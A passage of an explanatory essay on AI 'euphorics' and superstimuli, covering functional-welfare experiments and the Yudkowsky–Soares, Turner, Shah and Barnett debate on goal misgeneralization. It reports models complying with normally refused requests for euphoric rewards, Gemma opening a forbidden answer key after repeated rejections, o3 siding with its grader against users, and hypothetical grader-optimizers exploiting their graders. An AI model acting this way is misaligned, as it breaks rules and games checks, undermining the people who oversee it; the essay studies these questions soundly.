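The descriptions may also result from the preference rather than cause it. If the static has pushed some internal signal of pleasantness very high, a model that has to describe it may invent pleasant things to match. Researchers could check this by asking separate copies of the model how many kittens there are, what colour they are and where they sit. Consistent answers would suggest that the model detects kittens, while answers that agreed only in being pleasant would suggest invention.

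Text euphorics need a different explanation, since the passage about sunlight and bread does describe those things. But choosing it over a text about a cure for cancer doesn't show that the model would give up the cure. The choice doesn't affect whether anyone is cured, and the model may be comparing how pleasant the two descriptions are. A person might truthfully say that a comedy made her happier than a documentary about the end of smallpox, without thinking that the comedy matters more.

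### Applying the five tests

The agreement test gives the strongest evidence of a preference. If a model's choices, self-ratings and tone of writing were separate habits, optimizing an input for one would probably not change the others. They do change together, which suggests that they depend on a shared internal variable. That variable only partly explains ordinary answers. Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between self-ratings and choices across 42 models, so one accounts for roughly 22% of the variation in the other. The measures agreed more in larger models. Agreement also doesn't rule out that the model misread the image, since a misreading would affect all three measures.

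On the ordering test, the utilities fitted to ordinary conversations are related to what models do. Ren and colleagues told models that they could end a conversation by calling a function, and models called it more often in conversations with low utilities. The relationship was strong in some models and weak in others. Williams suggests another explanation, that a model may both end a conversation and report being sad about it because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate.

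The four-option task shows that models will learn which option leads to a euphoric, but they gave up nothing by choosing it. There is some evidence that they will also do things they would otherwise avoid to get one. Models complied more often with requests they would normally refuse when the researchers promised them further exposure to euphorics. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the effect was usually below 5 percentage points and rarely more than 10. This counts more against the preference being a reflex than against it being an error, because a model that was mistaken about a euphoric's value would also comply to get it.

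A knowledge test would separate the two readings better. Researchers could let the model inspect enlarged patches of a euphoric, compare it with random static and read other models' descriptions of it. They would then ask factual questions about the picture, rewarding correct answers, to check that the model had learned what it was. A model that had wanted kittens should now choose a photograph of kittens. If the model correctly described the picture as static and still worked to see it, that would be evidence against the error reading.

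Researchers could replace the network's internal representation of the euphoric with its representation of ordinary static and see whether the preference disappeared. They could also change the preference signal directly. Williams describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that tracked how much the model preferred each of several tasks. Strengthening the pattern made Gemma choose tasks it would otherwise have passed over. But removing it barely changed Gemma's normal choices, so the pattern is at most one part of how Gemma chooses. Strengthening the corresponding pattern in a larger Qwen model had no effect.

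### Images that work on only one model

A euphoric image made for one model has little or no effect on another, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*. This might seem to show that each model has its own strange tastes. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a way to think about it. They consider a network whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of numbers by which the network represents an image x internally, and w is a list of weights. A second network can compute exactly the same output from a different internal representation.

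For example, suppose the first network represents a picture as (3, 1) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3), and has weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. Changing the picture so that the first representation becomes (5, 1) also changes the second to (1, 5), and both outputs rise to 5. But if we keep the original picture and add 2 directly to the first stored number in each network, the first output rises to 5 and the second stays at 3.

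Directly changing a network's internal representation transfers even less well to a second network when the representations contain more numbers. If each representation has 4,096 numbers and the second is a random rotation of the first, the change that works best on the first network has on average about 1.2% as large an effect on the second, and is as likely to lower the output as to raise it.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Image changes designed to fool some of the classifiers fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal representations carried over much less.

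Soft prompts bypass the ordinary input, so we should expect them to fail on other models even if all the models have the same preferences. Euphoric images are ordinary inputs, so an image made for one model would work on another if both computed the same preference from every picture. Since these images don't transfer, the models must respond differently to this kind of noise. They could have different preferences, or they could all prefer kittens but differ in which noise they mistake for kittens. I expect the second to be more common, but the classifiers in this experiment were near-copies of one another, and models with different designs and training data have many more ways to differ.

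A simple check would be to show the second model a real photograph of kittens, or the first model's description of the noise. If the second model rated these highly, the two models would share a preference and differ only in how they interpret the noise.

### Pleasure, preference or performance

Williams argues that the evidence does not establish valence, meaning states that are pleasant or unpleasant to be in. A model might prefer one conversation to another without finding either pleasant, as a person can badly want something and get little pleasure from it. Or it might only be judging how the assistant in a transcript would feel. The researchers had put the transcripts in its input, and people can tell that a character is sad without being sad themselves.

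The model may also be role-playing. Asking which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may lead it to answer as a happy or sad character would. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, similarly told Gioino that the system might be representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Williams cites an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the same internal patterns represented the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters. This finding fits attribution or role-play better than feelings of the model's own, though people probably also use some of the same mental processes for their own emotions and other people's.

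The difference between valence and preference matters less than the other two differences when deciding whether a model's response reflects a preference or an error. A model that reliably pursues euphorics has an objective whether or not it enjoys them. But if the model is playing a character, the preference may disappear when the character changes. Williams proposes shifting a model towards different characters, such as a philosopher or an estate agent, and checking whether its apparent pleasures change to match.

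He also examines a maze study by Han and colleagues, who looked for a more general signal of how things are going for a model. They trained a small Qwen model to navigate a maze through text. At each step, the model read which emoji filled each neighbouring square and replied with a direction. One emoji brought a reward, another a penalty, and a third a very small penalty. The researchers averaged the network's activity when it reached the reward, did the same for the larger penalty, and subtracted its average activity on other walks from each. The two resulting patterns were nearly opposite, like the ends of a single scale.

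They then added these patterns to the network's activity during other tasks. The penalty pattern made the model doubt and restart its reasoning, refuse more requests, write more negatively and become less confident in its answers. The reward pattern did the opposite. Both also had these effects on models that had never trained on the maze, so training seems to have used a scale that was already there. Han and colleagues call this scale a "functional welfare axis" and describe it as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

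Williams replies that such an estimate need not be pleasant or unpleasant. A cool-headed chess player can follow how a game is going without feeling much about it. The study also didn't show that models act to move themselves up the scale, or learn from being moved along it. He suggests raising or lowering a model's position on the scale as it walks through the maze, with no other feedback, to see whether it learns to find the reward.

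The scale suggests that a euphoric could cause an error by falsely signaling that everything is going well, in addition to making a model see kittens. Researchers could measure whether euphorics move a model up the scale and whether it then becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

Williams considers euphorics "more like superstimuli" than drugs, because the four options led to pictures rather than directly changing the model's internal state. For a closer equivalent of a painkiller, he proposes giving a model three buttons: one that raises the supposed pleasure signal, one that lowers it and one that does nothing. If the signal works like pleasure, the model should keep pressing the first button, and press it more when the signal starts low.

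### A reply from three tests

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses "functional welfare" for welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. On this definition, researchers only have to show that talking about welfare helps predict what the model does, not that the model has a hidden feeling.

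Three tests have been proposed for whether a model has a supposed state. Several independent measures of the state should move together, and the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If training has changed the state, the trained model should also differ from the original when both continue the same conversation. This last test is needed because a model's earlier replies become part of its input, so a model that has learned to write calmly may keep writing calmly only because it is continuing a calm text.

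Jhaveri and colleagues tried the tests on Gemma 3 27B by rejecting its answers. After four rejections in conversations about ordinary requests, a judge rated its frustration at 4.58 out of 10, against 0.33 in similar conversations without rejection. After seven rejections, it broke rules in 65% of trials, against 49% after seven neutral replies. Most of the difference came from opening a forbidden answer key more often. But different measures peaked in different settings, and the effect did not carry over to correcting arithmetic errors. Jhaveri and colleagues count the first two tests as partly passed. Models trained to be less frustrated passed the third, breaking fewer rules when continuing the original model's conversations. Most of this improvement also appeared after neutral conversations, so the training may have made the models more obedient in general.

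Euphorics do fairly well on the first test, since choices, self-ratings and tone change together. The four-option task and the small rise in compliance are some evidence that they also pass the second. To adapt the third, researchers could give two copies of a model the same cheerful conversation, with the euphoric image removed from one. If the copies still behaved differently, the image would be affecting the model beyond setting a tone for it to continue.

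This only partly answers Williams. A state that passes all three tests helps predict behaviour, but it could still belong to a character the model is playing. It could also rest on a mistake, just as a person who wrongly believes she has won a lottery will show every sign of being happy.

*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* adds that making a model seem happier should not impair its ability to notice that it is failing. Standard capability tests may not detect such damage. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma towards a joyful character, its frustration fell, but the share of planted errors it caught also fell, from 40.5% to 24.5%.

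### Edits that look natural

Euphoric images look nothing like a model's usual inputs, so they are a poor guide to its everyday choices. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep et al. (2026) searched only for edits that look natural. They started with pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, and used an image editor to make each picture more appealing while keeping its main subject the same. Gemini 3 Flash compared the versions and gave reasons for its judgments, which a language model used to write new editing instructions.

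The researchers then asked nine models to choose between pairs of pictures, showing each pair in both orders. Simply asking the editor for a more appealing picture made a model 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to choose it. Two of the three optimization methods often added another 10 to 30 points. The edits added plants and warm lighting to hotels, showed houses at twilight with lusher gardens, and put job candidates in formal clothes.

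These edits also worked on people and on models other than the judge. In an online study, 154 participants chose the original pictures about 30% of the time, the simple edits 56% to 62% of the time, and the optimized ones 62% to 68% of the time. The edits seem to exploit something that many models and people share, unlike the noise that only one model identifies as kittens.

It is still unclear whether choosing the edited picture is a mistake. Photographing a house at twilight doesn't make it a better house, but Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits add minor amenities that could reasonably make an option more attractive. They also used an image editor to even out irrelevant differences between two pictures before the choice. Three rounds of this reduced the advantage of the optimized pictures for both models and people, but didn't remove it for the models. So part of the advantage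 came from presentation, but a model might favor warm lighting for its own sake or treat it as a sign of a good hotel. Telling the model that someone had added the lighting with an image editor would help distinguish these explanations, because a model choosing based on hotel quality should then ignore the lighting.

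## Would a capable agent seek out superstimuli?

In most of the cases so far, somebody other than the responding system supplied the superstimulus. An agent that plans well and has many options could seek one out or make one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, expect capable AI systems to do something like this, and their main example is what people eat. Alex Turner thinks whether an agent would do this depends on how it makes its choices.

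### From candy bars to ice cream

In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), Yudkowsky pointed out that a candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers ate. The essay doesn't mention AI, and it is mostly about sellers. A company that makes its video game 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers, so competition can push games well past the point where they harm players. Companies, rather than players, search for the most engaging game possible.

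Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same example to argue about what an AI would want. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that natural selection could tie pleasure to sweetness much more easily than to nutrition, because our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand what nutrition is. People later invented ice cream. SuperSummary's guide to the book notes that some people even choose sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became large once technology improved.

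Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Training gives an agent drives towards things that went along with success, which may differ from what its designers wanted.
2. The difference hardly shows during training, because the agent has few options there.
3. A more capable agent has more options, and some of them satisfy its drives far better than anything it met in training.
4. The agent will take those options even when it understands what its designers wanted.
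5. A world arranged to satisfy its drives as fully as possible would have little room for people.

The CoinRun agent is a small example of the first two premises, since nobody could tell that it was heading for the end of the level rather than the coin until the researchers moved the coin. Theory makes the third premise likely if "satisfy" means only "produce a stronger response". But an agent doesn't always want what produces a stronger response, so the argument needs "satisfy" to mean "be preferred by the agent".

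Food supports that reading better than beetles do. Someone who buys a diet cola usually knows that it has no calories, and often buys it for that reason. She wants the sweetness itself, and knowing that it comes from sucralose doesn't put her off. But she also uses what she knows to protect another goal, such as her health. Turner's reply relies on the fact that people often do this.

The fifth premise needs separate support. The supplement to the book's next chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, argues that people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. That is plausible for an agent that wants, for example, as many correct computer programs as possible. It is less clear for an agent that likes being thanked, which might keep people around or might replace them with programs that write thank-you notes.

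### Bear fat with honey

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that we can't predict what a capable AI would pursue. They imagine aliens who know that natural selection gave people a taste for fat, sugar and salt. The aliens might guess that people would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they probably wouldn't think of ice cream.

*And it was surprisingly good* describes serving bear fat this way to about ten people at a gathering of bloggers. Six of them filled in a survey. Bear fat and ice cream both averaged 8.5 out of 10. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one scored them equally. The tasters had volunteered, were rating ice cream from memory and may have enjoyed the novelty, so the scores are weak evidence about people in general. Yudkowsky replied that if bear fat were so good, somebody would be selling it in supermarkets.

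Several readers answered that bears are hard to farm. If that is the whole explanation, people who could make any food they liked would eat more bear fat, which is closer to what the aliens predicted. This is a problem because the argument depends on agents becoming harder to predict as they gain power. One reader who noticed this thought the argument survived, because people who could design any food and alter their own taste buds would probably choose something much stranger than either dish.

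*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that evolved tastes are quite normal, since people like ice cream and not jet fuel. Fuel has plenty of energy, but people can't digest it and it smells like something to avoid. Our ancestors met many poisons, so selection could have set some limits of this kind. If Staddon's argument about oversized eggs carries over, training will limit an AI's drives only where excess caused problems during training.

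### Valuing and grading

Turner's reply begins with how an agent makes decisions. A grader is anything that scores plans, such as a person's judgement or a network that predicts that judgement. A grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only aim is to find plans that the grader scores highly. An agent that values diamonds aims at diamonds instead, and uses that value to decide which plans to consider and which to drop.

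Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. Suppose the boy cares only about doing what she would rate as working hard. He has a model of her in his head and looks for plans that it rates highly. The table adds some ratings to Turner's example:

| Plan | Actual work | Rating from his model of his mother |
|---|---|---|
| Study for the maths test | a lot | 8 |
| Study near the gym teacher, whom she finds attractive | slightly less | 9 |
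| Scribble certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted 63 degrees | none | 10 million |

At first he can think only of the first plan, so he studies. As he gets smarter, he shifts towards the gym, and eventually he finds the blackboard. The symbols are a superstimulus for his model of his mother. Choosing them is not a mistake, because he wanted a high rating.

Now suppose he values hard work itself. On his way into school he meets friends who are talking about the video game *Fortnite*. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream in maths and learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. He has no reason to look for tricks like the one with the blackboard, and if he discovered it, he would foresee that it involves no work and lose interest.

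He can still make mistakes, such as reading about the brain and asking a friend to operate on him to make him more hardworking. Turner accepts that an agent can stumble into a plan that merely sounds good, but thinks it matters that the agent isn't searching for one. Suppose all plans are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If it considers three plans and picks the one that looks best, it will overestimate that plan by about 0.85 on average, compared with about 4.9 if it considers a million. A grader-optimizer has an incentive to keep searching, and it can also work out how the grader goes wrong and look for the plans the grader overrates most.

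Turner also discusses a person who likes sweets. Turner treats a value as an influence on decisions in certain situations, so this person's value leads her to reach for a sweet when she sees one, or to plan a trip to the shop when she is hungry. If we searched for the input that most activated the relevant parts of her brain, we would probably find something bizarre that involved no sweets, but her liking for sweets would still be real. On this account, the existence of such inputs is not evidence that a system lacks ordinary preferences or that it would pursue those inputs if it could.

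### Shah and Byrnes object

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that agents with values have a similar problem. The mother might try to raise a boy who values hard work and instead get one who values difficult challenges. He would enrol in ever harder courses and get worse marks. He wouldn't be fooling anyone, including himself, but his mother still wouldn't get what she wanted.

Shah makes the same point about an AI trained to make diamonds. Its trainers might accidentally reward it for a picture of diamonds, or for the thought that a plan will produce pretty, transparent rocks. It might then fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah accepts that a grader-optimizer may trick its grader, but argues that we have to compare that risk with the risk of giving an agent the wrong values.

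Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. One student may care a little more about marks and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. A grader that an agent optimizes against has to meet a much higher standard, because a single wildly overrated plan among all possible plans can ruin the result. Shah replied that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find its errors. For Shah, the worry about values was that an AI might have the wrong target altogether, such as transparent rocks, rather than a slightly different emphasis. Shah was still unsure which design was better.

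Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked who decides what counts as a trick. A programmer who wants diamonds might build an AI that values diamonds as the AI understands them. If the AI finds an odd way to make something that fits its idea of a diamond but not the programmer's, he will say it has exploited a loophole, while the AI will consider it a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes also thought Turner's criticisms applied mainly to simple graders that nobody updates.

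After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and narrowed the definition. Under the narrower definition, you are a grader-optimizer if your only goal in life is to find the plan that you would rate as most fun, but not if you just compare five plans for a day out with your brother and pick the one that sounds most fun.

That settles what Turner meant but doesn't answer Byrnes's question. An agent avoids inputs it regards as tricks, and it won't regard quartz as a trick if quartz is part of what it values. Turner's reply therefore counters the idea that a capable agent will look for ways to fool itself. It is a much weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because their ice cream eaters aren't fooled about anything.

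### The most typical face and the most face-like image

A related dispute began with Katja Grace, a researcher who had published counterarguments to the usual case for AI risk. Yudkowsky had long argued that human values are so complicated that an AI would probably miss something important. Grace pointed out that faces are complicated too, yet image generators learn to draw them without leaving out the nose.

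Soares replied that we should ask for the most face-like thing possible, and that the answer would not look like a face. The discussion that followed showed that this request can mean two things. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and setting them all to zero, the middle of their range, gives an ordinary face. A face detector scores pictures, and searching for the picture with the highest score usually gives something strange, as in the activation maximization experiments.

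An agent that scores possible outcomes and picks the best is doing the same thing as the search for the detector's favourite picture. One participant made the point with essays. To write a very good essay, you need to be able to tell good essays from bad ones, and being able to produce typical essays isn't enough. (The single most likely text under a language model isn't a typical essay either. It tends to be extremely short, or the same word over and over if you correct for length.)

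Grace's defenders answered that a detector by itself is a poor way to make pictures, and that modern systems get good results by combining it with a generator. Suppose a system produces each kind of picture in proportion to 10 raised to the power

log₁₀(frequency) + w × score

Here "frequency" is how often the generator would produce such a picture by itself, "score" is the detector's output, and w is the weight on that score. The table gives the total for three kinds of picture at different weights.

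| Picture | Frequency | Score | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | nearly always | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Unusually clear face | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1.5 | 6 | 24 |
| Static that excites the detector | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 50 | −75 | −50 | 50 |

The detector stays the same while the weight changes. At a weight of 0.5, the system mostly draws ordinary faces. At 1, it draws ten unusually clear faces for each ordinary one, which is an improvement. At 3, it draws almost only static.

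Many real systems are somewhere between the extremes. In best-of-n sampling, for example, extreme errors are rare unless there are a great many drafts. An agent that thinks of a few familiar plans and chooses one is similarly protected. Shah warned, though, that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because safety also depends on how the agent came up with them.

People who worry about AI risk reply that this protection works by keeping the agent close to what is familiar, but people will want a very capable AI to do things that nobody has done before. Their opponents point out that people can plan unfamiliar futures without much trouble. The comparison with faces can't settle this, because a face generator only has to draw faces. Face generators are good evidence that networks can learn complicated concepts, but an AI could learn human values equally well and still not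 care about them.

### Breeding dogs and training networks

AI training may also be more like dog breeding than natural selection, because developers choose the texts and tasks that a model learns from and what to reward. Breeding has gone fairly well for people. Dogs have a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression.

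The comparison with dogs still leaves the worry about superstimuli. One of its defenders concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who would love them and play with them more than any person could. Such an owner would be a superstimulus for a dog, and breeding has done nothing to prevent dogs from preferring one, because no dog has ever had the choice.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give another reason to doubt the evolutionary analogy. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so Barnett et al. compare it with human learning. A child raised in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is wrong will very probably come to think so too.

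The CoinRun agent shows that training every connection directly doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the intended goal. But a little variety in the coin's position made a large difference, and developers can make corrections like this when they know what to vary.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little, because training would make it act friendly whatever it wanted. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings in home-made biscuits might be planning to poison the office, but you would not believe it without specific evidence. They add that the misbehaviour cited in the book's supplement, such as blackmail and flattery, is human rather than alien.

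They wrote this in November 2025. Since then, Højmark and colleagues have tested one relevant prediction on OpenAI's o3 and found that later versions sided more with their grader against users and developers. This is evidence that training can produce aims its designers didn't intend, but not that those aims will become unrecognizable as an agent's options grow, which is the part of the theory Barnett and colleagues find least supported.

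They also say that strange responses to inputs such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, are weak evidence about future AI. Nobody has shown that superintelligent systems will operate in environments where inputs are selected adversarially. On Turner's distinction, a grader-optimizer would select such inputs for itself, whereas an agent with ordinary values would meet them only if someone else supplied them. Someone else might well supply them, as the game companies in Yudkowsky's essay do. Sellers already have a reason to edit their hotel photographs to suit the AI models that choose between them.

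### People who refuse drugs

Addictive drugs are the closest thing people have to a superstimulus for reward itself. Many people know that a drug would give them more pleasure than anything else in their week, and still don't want to try it. Some also avoid milder temptations. One reader of *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* had never played *World of Warcraft* because he strongly suspected he would become addicted. Another suggested that people who can't resist candy bars look for a workplace without a vending machine.

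Turner's account predicts this behaviour. People foresee that the superstimulus would damage things they care about, so they plan to avoid it, as the boy did when he walked away from the conversation about *Fortnite*. If people were simply trying to maximize a reward signal in the brain, those who understood drugs best should be the most eager to take them.

There is another explanation. *Recursion in AI is scary but let's talk solutions* points out that drugs have costs, such as hangovers and poor health, and that people may be taking these into account. On this view, someone who refuses a drug is still maximizing reward but over a longer period. An AI trained entirely on reward might expect no hangover. (Most current models also learn from other kinds of training.)

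To separate these explanations, we could imagine a harmless pill that gives a mathematician the full satisfaction of solving a great problem without her having solved it. If she only wanted that feeling, she should take the pill and give up mathematics. If she refuses, she can't be avoiding the harm that drugs do, so her refusal would suggest that she wants to solve the problem itself. Many people say they would refuse, but answers to hypothetical questions are weaker evidence than real choices, and someone who refuses may suspect that the pill isn't harmless.

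Other people do take drugs, and some can't stop. Another reader of the 2007 essay noted that when distilled liquor reached new parts of the world, several generations of serious abuse often followed. This suggests people are worse at resisting a superstimulus that is new to them. The essay argues that our self-control evolved to handle the temptations our ancestors faced, and may not be strong enough for anything much more tempting.

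These cases only partly support Yudkowsky and Soares. A person who drinks against her considered preference, like the smoker who pays for a clinic, isn't wholeheartedly using her intelligence to arrange the world around the drug. But addiction shows that an agent can value other things, fully understand the superstimulus and still pursue it.

People often refuse drugs they have heard about but never tried, and trying one can change what they want. An AI that is still learning could be in the same position, like Turner's cleaning robot before it first covers its sensor.

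### When an agent learns of its own superstimulus

Suppose an agent has learned to collect diamonds in a game. Its designers find a picture that excites its diamond detector ten times as strongly as a real diamond does. They put the picture in one room and diamonds in another, and give the agent good evidence of what the picture is and how it affects the detector. The different views then lead to different predictions:

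| What the agent is like | What it should do | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| It wants a high reading from the detector | goes to the picture, and finds another way in if the door is shut | it leaves the picture alone when nothing stands in its way |
| It values diamonds | collects diamonds, and may shut the door on the picture | it keeps going back to the picture |
| It values something broader, such as clear stones | ignores the picture, but also collects quartz | it leaves quartz alone even when quartz is easier to get |
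| It acts out of habit | carries on as it did before it had the evidence | its route changes with what it has learned |

Turner expects a capable agent with ordinary values to behave as in the second row. Shah and Byrnes are more worried about the third, in which the agent isn't fooled by the picture but its designers still don't get what they wanted. Barnett and colleagues would expect the agent's choice to follow from its training. In their view, an agent rewarded only for diamonds, in varied enough games, would ignore both the picture and the quartz.

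Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what the agent would choose, so no single choice could refute them. But their argument implies that the agent should choose things less like ordinary diamonds as its options widen. Researchers could test this by giving agents new objects and abilities a few at a time, including the ability to make stones of their own design. If capable agents kept choosing ordinary diamonds, that would count against the argument, though Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the agents were not yet capable enough.

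The researchers should run the test with the agent's training both on and off. If the agent avoids the picture while training is off, that supports Turner's view. But if training is on and the picture also brings reward, a single accidental visit might strengthen whatever led the agent there, and the agent might soon seek it out. An agent that understood this could refuse even a first look, as some people refuse to try a drug even once. Nobody has run such a test with euphorics.
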